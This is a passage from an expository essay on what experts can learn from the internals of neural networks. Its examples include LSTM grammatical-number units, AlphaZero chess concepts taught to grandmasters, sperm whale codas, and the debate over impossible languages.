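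Among the newer networks, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, stayed within about three percentage points of people in every column. Similar accuracy doesn't show that CLIP works the way people do. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier research in which even robust models made different mistakes from people. Their 12 networks don't include the large multimodal chat models now in use, so how those compare with people remains open.

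### Do these findings apply to other networks?

The features that image classifiers relied on depended on their architecture, their training and the subject of the images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different kinds of images, it relied most on local shape for everyday photographs. It was more sensitive to colour when trained on medical images, and to texture when trained on aerial and satellite images. The claim that "CNNs are biased towards texture" was therefore too general, whichever side was right about ImageNet.

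Even networks with the same architecture and training data can differ in shape bias. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of a network that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate, but their shape bias on the psychologists' photographs varied, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The bias also rose and fell within a single network during training. A researcher who compared one copy of each of two architectures could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the architecture.

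Part of the difficulty is deciding what it means for two networks to have the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond. For the plural neuron in BERT, they would give these claims:

| Kind of correspondence | Claim about other language models |
|---|---|
| Functional | They have a neuron that makes plural determiners more likely |
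| Positional | The neuron is near the top of the network |
| Developmental | It forms after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | It gets its input from components that detect plural nouns |
| Configurational | Its weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

A finding can generalise in one of these ways but not another. Trott tested this on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In every model, these heads began to form after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

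Trott deliberately chose an easy case, since looking at the previous token is simple and useful to any language model. Trott also measured only where the heads direct their attention, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. Still, if position varies this much between runs that differ only in their random starting values, a claim such as "layer 9 handles plurals" should count as weak evidence about any other network. The BERT pipeline is also a claim about position. Tenney and colleagues found a similar order in versions of BERT with 12 and 24 layers, but both versions share a design and training method, and they used the same questionable summary measures for both.

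Trott also suggests that mechanisms are more likely to recur if they are closely tied to predicting the next token than if researchers define them by abstract human concepts. If so, labels taken from linguistics would be less likely to describe mechanisms that recur. Number agreement is a partial exception because it is a linguistic concept that also helps predict the next word, and the asymmetry between plural and singular has now appeared in several models. A distinction that affects the next word less, such as the one between arguments and adjuncts, may be less consistent.

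The most direct check is to train the same network several times, each from a different random start, and repeat the analysis on each copy. Few people can do this for a large model. As Trott notes, most developers do not release repeated training runs, so an outside researcher who finds a feature in one of their models can't tell whether it would appear again if the developer retrained the model.

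## New hypotheses for experts from a network's internals

Experts can also take ideas from a network back to their own field. A researcher who finds a mechanism inside a network can work out what else should be true if people use something similar, and experts can then test that prediction outside the network. Two possible starting points are the factors that the filler-gap study suggested, such as how common a construction is, and the workspace findings in Claude. Neither study tested these ideas on people, so they remain findings about networks.

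### Two units that carry grammatical number

One group did progress from studying a network's units to running an experiment on people. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that was common in language modelling before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and has no attention, so its activations must carry any information it will use later. This one had 1,300 units and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text.

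The researchers switched off one unit at a time and checked how often the network still preferred the correct verb. Two of the units had the largest effect. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than ten percentage points, and guessing would score 50%.

| Sentence opening | Intact network | "Plural" unit off | "Singular" unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100% | little change | little change |
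| The boys near the car | 92% | 48% | little change |
| The boy | 100% | little change | little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87% | little change | 54% |

Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell, C, which the network updates at every word t:

C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · c_t

The candidate value c_t depends on the current word and on what came before it. The gates f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1; f_t determines how much of the old content stays, and i_t how much of the candidate is added. Suppose that f is 0, i is 1 and c is 0.9 at "boys". The cell then holds 0.9. If f is 1 and i is 0 throughout "near the car", the cell still holds 0.9 at the verb, regardless of the candidate value at "car". The gates and cells of both units behaved almost exactly like this.

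These two units therefore follow the number of the subject. About ten others follow the number of the most recent noun, which explains why the network without the plural unit still got "The boys greet" right. Lakretz and colleagues also found a unit whose activity tracks the structure of the sentence. It has strong connections to the two number units and probably helps control when they store and release a number.

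In a follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in Italian on 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values. In 19 of them, the most important unit carried grammatical number past an intervening noun in the same way, though in seven of these a single unit stored both singular and plural. When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, removing two units was enough on average to reduce the networks to guessing, and removing more made them choose the singular most of the time. The singular therefore acts as a default, much as in the "privative" arrangement that Solinsky and Pakhomov later suggested for Pythia.

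### A prediction about nested sentences

Because the network has so few long-range number units, it should be able to carry only one grammatical number over a distance at a time. In "The boy that the farmers near the car watch knows the daughters", these units hold the singular of "boy" until "knows". Only the short-range units are free to record the plural of "farmers", and they switch to the singular at "car". The network should therefore predict "watches" rather than "watch". It should make fewer errors on "knows", even though "knows" is further from its subject.

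Lakretz and colleagues tested this with four kinds of Italian sentence, translated here:

| | Second subject next to its verb | Second subject separated from its verb |
|---|---|---|
| One clause after the other | The son says that the boy loves | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| One clause inside the other | The son that the boy observes avoids | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

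The network made almost no errors in the top row. In the bottom right, when the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb because it usually gave that verb the outer subject's number. In the bottom left, it made fewer errors and stayed above chance.

If people also rely on a small, specialised store, they should make more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one in nested sentences whose subjects differ in number. In these sentences, they should also make more errors on the inner verb when something separates it from its subject.

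In the test, sixty-one Italian-speaking psychology students read 540 sentences, one word every half second, in two sessions on different days. A third were acceptable, a third had a verb with the wrong grammatical number, and the rest were fillers with other violations. The students pressed a key when they noticed something wrong, and missing an incorrect verb counted as an error.

The results confirmed the first prediction, that a mismatch between the two subjects would increase errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one. They did not confirm the second. Separating the inner verb from its subject increased errors, but not significantly. In the hardest condition, where the network performed below chance, people performed just above it (p = 0.028).

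The first result is a problem for some existing theories. If errors simply grew with distance, the outer verb would be harder than the inner one. In another theory, the grammatical number of an interfering noun spreads up through the sentence's structure until it reaches the subject. Here the interfering noun is the outer subject, which is already higher than the inner subject, so its number would have to spread down.

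However, psycholinguists already knew that people find clauses inside other clauses difficult, and many accounts of memory could predict more errors there. The second prediction, which failed, depended more closely on the network's peculiar division into long-range and short-range units. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people have a similar mechanism. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people and the network may differ in degree, with the network able to hold one long-range number and people two. If so, people should fail at three, which researchers could test.

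Scoring "above chance" also means less for the students than for the network. The network chose between two verb forms, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The students reported violations, and about two-thirds of the sentences had one. A student who pressed the key at random on two-thirds of the sentences would miss only a third of the wrong verbs.

### Lampinen's reply

The students had instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each session, and feedback after every answer, whereas the network had only the openings of the sentences. In a 2022 reply, Andrew Lampinen argued that this unequal preparation undermines the claim that people can process these sentences and language models cannot. He gave large language models a short prompt, with much less material than the students' training, and they did better than the students. They also correctly processed deeper nesting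 than the students had seen. When he reanalysed the students' answers, he found that they may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at the beginning of the experiment.

Lampinen's models were transformers, which can use attention to look back at an earlier subject. His results therefore don't show that the LSTM could have done better with a prompt, and the account of its two units still holds. But they do remove the general contrast between people and language models, and they show how easily a prediction from one architecture can fail in the next.

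### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its activations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts that the program has and people lack (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

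Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so they used the program's own preferences. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Let z⁺ be the network's activation at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ its activation at the same step of a worse one. The method looks for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t,

and among all such vectors it takes the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. (As written, v = 0 would always win, so the search needs some minimum difference between the two sides.)

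Suppose the minimum difference is 1, the chosen continuation has activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the worse one has (1, 1) and (1, 2). Then v = (1, 0) works, with differences of 1 and 2. The vector (1, −1) also works, but its absolute values add up to 2 instead of 1, so the search picks (1, 0). Favoring vectors with few nonzero entries and small values is meant to remove irrelevant information from the concept.

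Schut and colleagues took their positions from cases where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, which should favour ideas that the program learned late. They then filtered the vectors twice:

- **Can another program learn it?** They collected positions that fit a vector and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.
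- **Is it new?** They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from the network's activations on human games, and then from its activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 vectors, about 17 would pass both filters. The second filter measures novelty by what occurs in human games, so a plan that strong players understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

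Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
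|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives +6 for the fourth player, which would be right if that player had solved 7 of 16. The players' combined result rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles, an ordinary standard error over the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.32. The average would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so there probably was an improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

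The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Schut and colleagues also trained the student program on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from those, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or just that AlphaZero's answer is usually the strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for unusual ideas anyway. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, and random assignment can't even that out with only four puzzles per concept. As a control, half the grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Because so few players are this strong, that version might be more practical with ordinary grandmasters.

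The players' comments suggest that the ideas were at least unfamiliar. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. In another puzzle for the same concept, the same player called AlphaZero's plan useful but "not natural". Yet Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so if the grandmasters did learn the concept, neither they nor the researchers can properly name it.

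### Sperm whale codas

Biologists don't know what sperm whales' calls mean, or even which properties of the sound could carry meaning. The whales exchange codas, short series of clicks that biologists classify by number and timing. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023) trained a network to imitate 2,209 recorded codas and then examined what it had learned to control.

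Their system has three parts. A generator turns five code numbers and 95 random numbers into sound, a second network is trained to distinguish this sound from real recordings, and a third is trained to recover the five code numbers from the sound alone. The generator therefore has to produce convincing codas in which each code number has a recognisable effect. Because there are only five code numbers, it should use them for properties that matter.

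To find out what a code number does, Beguš and colleagues set it to a series of values, kept the other four at zero, and generated sounds from the same 2,500 sets of random numbers at each value. The effect of a value t on, say, the number of clicks Y is the average of Y(t) − Y(t′), where t′ is a baseline value. Since only the code number changes, any consistent difference must come from it.

One code number increased the number of clicks and made them more closely and more evenly spaced. Earlier research by Gero and others had found the same connection in real codas. The best evidence in the study is that the network produced codas with more than five clicks, including some that resemble a known nine-click whale coda, although its training recordings contained none longer than five. Other results suggested that the sound of the clicks themselves, in particular their average frequency, may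 carry information.

Some of the details are less secure. The clearest effects appeared when the code numbers were set as high as 12.5, but those numbers never exceeded 1 in training, so the effects may be as artificial as the misleading plural feature in Pythia. The output also became noisier, and when the click detector found several possible readings of a noisy sound, it chose the most evenly spaced one, which could make codas look more regular than they were. The first code number was also not the only one that affected the number of clicks. In the published averages, raising it from 1 to 12.5 added about 0.9 clicks, but raising one of the others removed about one click. Beguš and colleagues single out the first because the effects of the others level off.

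The lead about frequency was the most useful to biologists because they could check it without the network. Beguš and other researchers later looked for it in the recordings and reported two recurring frequency patterns, which they compared to vowels. This shows that the patterns exist outside the network, though not that they mean anything to a whale. A click also sounds different from different directions, so an analysis has to rule out the microphone's position as the cause of the patterns. A stronger test would be to play whales codas that differ only in their frequency pattern and see whether the whales respond differently.

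### Can language models inform theories of human language?

Chess players and whale biologists can use ideas from a network without assuming that people or whales work like the network. Chess players, for example, can test a plan by seeing whether it wins games. The predictions in the LSTM study, however, relied on the assumption that people might store grammatical number in a way similar to the network's. Researchers have debated at length in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* whether this kind of assumption is ever reasonable.

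In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models serve linguists as model systems, not as replacements for theories, much as a biologist uses an animal that is easier to study than a human. Researchers can control a network's training, repeat it and intervene on any unit, none of which they can do with a person. Futrell and Mahowald reject two extreme positions, that language models are as irrelevant to linguistics as submarines are to the study of fish, and that they have made linguistic theory obsolete.

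They also answer the objection that a network is flexible enough to imitate anything, so we learn nothing from its success with language. They use controlled comparisons to examine which structures a network learns. Raw probabilities are not a reliable measure of grammaticality. For example, GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower than the 2⁻⁴⁹ or so it gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old", because the grammatical sentence has rarer words.

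Philip Resnik objects that two systems can behave the same way but use different algorithms, as in his example of the two ways to compute factorials. In his commentary he imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything ever written, and he sees no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to match ours. Sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Resnik also thinks language is less likely than vision to push different systems towards the same solution, because it consists of quite distinct subproblems.

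Nair and Phillips raise a similar objection from psycholinguistics. They accept that language models are very good at estimating how difficult a sentence will be. But psycholinguists want to know what computations the mind performs at each word, and a good estimate of difficulty doesn't reveal those computations.

Futrell and Mahowald still expect similar representations in different systems, partly because they doubt that people process sounds, grammar and meaning as separately as Resnik assumes. They cite experiments that point to more unified processing. On the shark analogy, they think dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, even if it hunted differently from a dolphin. The scientists would have to ask which parts of their theory apply to catching prey in general and which apply only to dolphins.

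That is a good defence of studying models, but most of Resnik's point still stands. A dolphin scientist who finds an electric sense in sharks has learned something about sharks and has a new question to ask about dolphins, but she has no evidence yet that dolphins have such a sense. In the case of the number units, the network's errors resembled people's in several ways, which Lakretz and colleagues call remarkable, but the detail that depended most on the network's mechanism did not carry over to people. On present evidence, Resnik is right about what a network can establish, and Futrell and Mahowald are right that networks are worth studying.

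### What a network finding supports at each level

The disagreement is easier to handle with Marr's levels, because a finding about a network can support quite different conclusions at each of them.

At the computational level, a network can refute a claim that something is impossible. Linguists argued for decades that nobody could learn certain grammatical patterns from the statistics of text without built-in rules. A network that learns such a pattern from text shows that weaker built-in assumptions are enough. This doesn't show that children learn the same way, but the case against the linguists' claim is stronger if the network's experience is comparable to a child's. The Italian LSTM learned from about 80 million words, and a child hears fewer than 30 million in its first three years. That gap is much smaller than the one for today's large models.

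At the algorithmic level, a mechanism found in a network is a hypothesis about how people might do the task. Testing it requires evidence from people, which is most useful where the hypothesis and its rivals predict different errors. A mechanism in which a single unit stores one grammatical number is a good hypothesis in this sense, because it predicts exactly which verb people should get wrong.

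The implementation level offers experts the least, since no part of the brain corresponds to unit 776 of an LSTM, but findings at this level can still suggest questions. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the network stores grammatical number in single units because its gates act on one unit at a time, and some neuroscientists believe the brain has gates too. Researchers could first train similar networks without gates and see whether the number units disappear. If they do, neuroscientists would have a reason to look for equally local storage where they think the brain's gates are.

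## The risks of relying on expert opinion, and the safeguards

Lakretz and colleagues predicted how Italian readers would misjudge nested sentences, and the readers' responses contradicted them on one point. An expert's opinion about a network often gets no such test. It can mislead researchers in several ways, one of which arises before the expert has said anything about the network.

### Which grammar does the network use?

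A researcher who trains a probe to read grammar needs sentences with known structures, and for those she depends on somebody's theory. How much the theory matters became clearer when Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, ran the same probe with two of them. One was Universal Dependencies (UD), the scheme that Brinkmann and colleagues later used for their cross-language features. The other was Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). Both link each word to the word it depends on, but UD connects nouns and verbs directly, whereas SUD gives more importance to small words such as "has" and "from". For "The dog has chased the cat from the room", they differ as follows:

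| | UD | SUD |
|---|---|---|
| Top word of the sentence | chased | has |
| "From" depends on | room | chased |
| "Room" depends on | chased | from |
| Steps from the top word to "room" | 1 | 3 |

Both analyses are valid. UD makes English look more like languages that express "from" with a word ending, while SUD shows how they differ.

The probe learns a matrix B such that ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² is close to the number of steps between words i and j, where h_i and h_j are the words' activations. A second probe estimates each word's distance from the top word, and an algorithm combines the two into a complete structure. Kulmizev and colleagues scored the result by the share of words linked to the correct word. They tested BERT and ELMo, an older recurrent model, on 13 languages.

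On average, both models fitted UD better than SUD, by up to four percentage points in BERT. For Italian and Japanese, the gap in BERT's best layers was more than ten points. But Basque fitted SUD better, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference. A researcher might have concluded that BERT connects nouns and verbs directly after studying only Italian, or the opposite after studying only Basque.

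The preference may also reflect the probe more than the networks, since the probe may recover flat structures more easily. SUD structures usually have more levels, and the more levels SUD added in a language, the more the probe favoured UD (correlation 0.82). Japanese structures average 4.4 levels in UD and 8.2 in SUD, while Turkish ones average 3.0 and 3.4. Kulmizev and colleagues found that full parsers did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD is not harder to learn in general. However, training the parser also adjusted BERT itself, which the probe cannot do, so SUD may still be harder for the probe.

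Testing rival theories side by side is the obvious remedy, and here it exposed a problem that nobody could have seen with UD alone. However, it only ranks the theories that researchers thought to include. Researchers could go further by comparing UD and SUD on sentences where both give structures with the same number of levels, or by adding a third, meaningless scheme whose structures have as many levels as SUD's.

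Experts can also judge a whole model by a single theory. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, criticises linguists who judge language models by how well they conform to generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, and calls this "self-serving and unscientific". That criticism is fair if the linguists count every mismatch against the model alone, but it seems too harsh if they accept that a mismatch may also count against the theory.

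### When people are the only standard

Experts on language and thought have mostly studied people, so they tend to compare networks with people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes this can cause.

They call one of them auxiliary oversight, which means assuming that a model that fails a test lacks the ability in question, when something else may have caused the failure. They give three kinds of cause:

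- The test demands something extra. Hu and Frank found that models often did worse when asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities of the two sentences. The question also requires the ability to talk about grammar.
- The model has too little room to compute. A model that answers a hard problem wrongly in one step may solve it if it can write out its working.
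- Another mechanism gets in the way. A small network that learns arithmetic can contain a general method for adding while memorised answers still interfere with it.

Lampinen's objection to comparing language models with Italian students is an example of the first kind, because the students had received training and the models had not.

Mechanistic chauvinism is the opposite error, made when the model succeeds. The expert sees that the model uses a different method from people and concludes that it doesn't really have the ability. Millière and Rathkopf think the important question is whether the method is general. An unfamiliar way of adding may be general, unlike a table of memorised sums.

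The arithmetic networks provide a good example of how human categories can hide a mechanism. In a 2022 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a maximum. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. People add the numbers and subtract 12. The network had instead learned to treat numbers as angles and add by rotating, using identities such as

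cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours are 150°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, or two o'clock. The network used a much larger clock and several rotation speeds at once. A mathematics teacher who searched the network for the step "subtract 12" would have found nothing, and might have concluded that it had memorised the answers.

It helps to have a test for representation that does not mention people. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state R represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

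1. R carries information about z. In symbols, H(R) − H(R|z) > 0, where H(R) is the uncertainty about R and H(R|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it lets the system behave in a z-related way that survives small changes in circumstances.
4. R plays a causal part in that behaviour.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents only the streets. Someone who used it to mop up milk wouldn't be using it as a map. The angles in the arithmetic network meet all four conditions, although no pupil adds using angles.

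The conditions don't tell a researcher which z to try, so researchers still draw on human concepts to choose one. Millière and Rathkopf accept this, and suggest using human abilities as a template for starting the search, then revising both the concept and the description of the mechanism as evidence comes in. An expert who labels features should therefore be free to answer "regular, but I have no name for it". If the form offers only textbook categories, she will probably pick the nearest one.

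Theories of consciousness have a worse form of the same difficulty. *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that even if everything conscious in people and other vertebrates is in a global workspace, this would not show that the same holds for every possible system, such as an octopus, which does much of its processing in separate parts of its body. So the neuroscientists who examined Claude could establish that it resembles people in certain ways, but they can't use their theory to determine how much the resemblance matters outside the animals the theory was based on.

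### Claims about what networks cannot learn

Experts have also confidently said that certain kinds of network will never do certain things, and some of these judgements have held up poorly. Futrell and Mahowald reconstruct one argument against language models as follows: human language consists of structures, not just strings of words; language models learn statistics from strings; Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics can't capture grammar; therefore, language models can't learn grammar.

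Chomsky's point was correct for the models of his time. A simple model of that kind uses counts to estimate the probability of each word given the one before it, then multiplies these probabilities. Nobody had written "green ideas" or "ideas sleep", so the model gives "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" a probability of zero. It also gives zero to "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", so its probabilities don't distinguish the grammatical sentence from the ungrammatical one.

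Futrell and Mahowald reply that the conclusion does not follow for other models, because a system may represent more than the kind of input it learned from. Children learn from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. A model's use of probabilities does not rule out structure either, since linguists have long had grammars that build hierarchical structures and give each one a probability.

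This reply shows only that a network could learn grammar, and experiments are needed to show whether a particular network has. English questions are a standard test. To turn "The dog that has slept is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves "is", the verb of the main clause. Moving "has" instead, because it comes first, would produce "Has the dog that slept is hungry?" In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to form questions learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 study in which Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but a more realistic training task, and the models learned the correct rule. Anyone who had concluded in 2018 that this data could not teach a network the correct rule would have been wrong.

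In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticized a neural network that learned English past tenses. Much of their criticism concerned its odd way of encoding sounds. This criticism was valid, but later researchers dropped that encoding and kept using neural networks.

Futrell and Mahowald take a side in this debate, but they concede that the structures found in language models are sometimes wrong and don't always generalise as people's do. When optimists or sceptics claim that networks can or cannot learn something, they should name the type of network, the training and the test, so that others can tell when the claim no longer holds.

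### Impossible languages

The longest-running of these disputes is about languages that people supposedly could not learn, such as one whose grammar depends on counting words. In 2023, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn both kinds of language equally easily. If they are right, we have less reason to expect to find linguists' categories inside a language model, because the way it learns would not favor human languages.

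Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, noted that supporters of the claim had cited just one experiment, a 2020 study of recurrent networks by Mitchell and Bowers. So they altered a collection of English text in various ways and trained five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. They measured learning by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

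| Change to the text | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | messy his bookshelf he very cleans | Hardest to learn |
| One fixed random order for each sentence length | the same reordering for all six-word sentences | Next hardest |
| Fixed reordering within groups of three words | his he cleans bookshelf very messy | Close to English |
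| Everything after a marker R reversed | He cleans R bookshelf messy very his | Close to English with the marker |
| Marker for the verb's number (S) placed four words late | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | Very close to English with S beside the verb |

The unaltered order was the easiest in every comparison, though sometimes by very little. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the evidence challenges Chomsky's claim.

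Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that any learner would struggle with the two hardest altered versions of English, because one had no word order to learn and the other amounted to a different language for each sentence length. They think the result that matters is that GPT-2 learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the GPT-2 study, respond that every altered version was harder than English.

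Both descriptions of the results are accurate. The two sides disagree about how large a difference must be to count, and nobody settled that before the models were trained.

Linguists also disagree about whether people can learn "impossible" languages. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which volunteers learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Other linguists cite the same experiment for the opposite view, because the two versions engaged different brain regions. People may have solved the impossible version as a puzzle, without using their ordinary capacity for language.

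If that is right, researchers should compare mechanisms rather than learning speed. Kallini and colleagues did so for the versions with a displaced marker. They copied activations from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject and checked whether the model then predicted the plural marker. In all three versions, including the natural one, information about the subject's number stayed at the subject until about the third layer and then moved to the last word before the marker. GPT-2 therefore seems to use the same route for the natural rule and the counting rule. This could be a difference from people that the learning curves don't show. However, the test copied a layer's whole output at one word, so it shows where the information is but not how the model counts to four.

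Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, then extended the learning test to nine languages with six alterations each. The original was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, almost exactly the number expected by chance (p = 0.892). The result depended heavily on the alteration. When they swapped neighbouring words, the original was easier in eight of the nine languages. When they reversed whole sentences, or exchanged the first and third words, it was easier in only two of the nine.

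This is a serious failure to replicate, but it has weaknesses of its own. Many of the paired learning curves nearly coincided, and the test counts a tiny difference the same as a large one. The reported computing time suggests that Ziv and colleagues trained one model per version, so they can't say how many differences would reverse with another random start. They also used different text, tokenization and training settings, and admit that these choices could have changed the results. They argue that a sound link between learning curves and human biases shouldn't be so fragile. That seems right, but such fragility weakens the case for either conclusion.

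*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested showed some human-like preferences, but that real languages as a group were not easier for them to learn than impossible ones.

Some critics object to the choice of languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) calls the ranking from more to less impossible arbitrary, because no linguistic measure supports it. Tim Hunter complained that the study never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases. In the natural version the marker is right beside the verb, so GPT-2 may have preferred that version only because the marker was near. A better comparison for "four words after the verb" would be "at the end of the verb's phrase", which is often just as far from the verb but is the kind of rule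 human languages use.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, propose turning the dispute into a research programme. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, state what each property of the model is supposed to correspond to in people, alter the model accordingly and test it again. For example, current models remember long stretches of text almost perfectly. If limited memory is what makes some languages impossible for people, a model with less memory should have more difficulty learning those languages. An experiment could prove this prediction wrong, so testing it is better than arguing about what networks can do "by design".

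The claim is false as Chomsky and his co-authors worded it, because GPT-2 learns some impossible languages much less well than English. Bowers and Mitchell are right that this was an easy test to pass. We don't yet know whether language models share the subtler limits that linguists care about, and the studies that trained GPT-2, a 2019 design, cannot settle that question for today's models.

### Experts with a theory to defend

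In the dispute over impossible languages, the researchers who run the experiments also interpret them, and each side finds support for its earlier view. Dehaene and Naccache were in a similar position when they assessed Claude by their own theory of consciousness. One remedy is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment, what each theory predicts and how they will interpret each result. Neutral researchers then carry out the experiment.

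The Cogitate Consortium did this for two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). One was Dehaene's version of global workspace theory. The other, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration, which its supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain. The researchers used three methods to record brain activity in 256 people as the participants looked at images shown for varying lengths of time.

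| Theory | A prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the cortex stay synchronised for as long as the person sees the image | No such sustained synchronisation |
| Global workspace | Activity ignites again when the image disappears | Generally no ignition at that point |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex represents what the person sees | Only for some aspects of the image |

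Each theory also made some correct predictions. For example, activity in some areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, and frontal areas synchronised with early visual ones. The experiment did not produce a winner, and Dehaene was still defending his theory when he wrote about Claude in 2026. The experiment was valuable because it put the failures on record. Without the written predictions, either camp could have presented the same data as broadly favourable.

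A similar test on a language model should be easier, since researchers can repeat it as often as they like. It would suit a disagreement that Schwitzgebel describes. Dehaene holds that information enters the workspace completely or not at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees, so information might reach some processes and not others. Gurnee and colleagues have already fed Claude mixtures of two countries and seen its activations switch abruptly from one to the other. They could gradually change the mixture again and record where Claude's answer switches on each of several tasks, such as naming the country, giving its capital and avoiding its name. On Dehaene's theory, all the tasks should switch together. Clearly different switching points would favour Dennett. Each side would have to say in advance how large a gap counts as "different".

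### Do experts improve the results?

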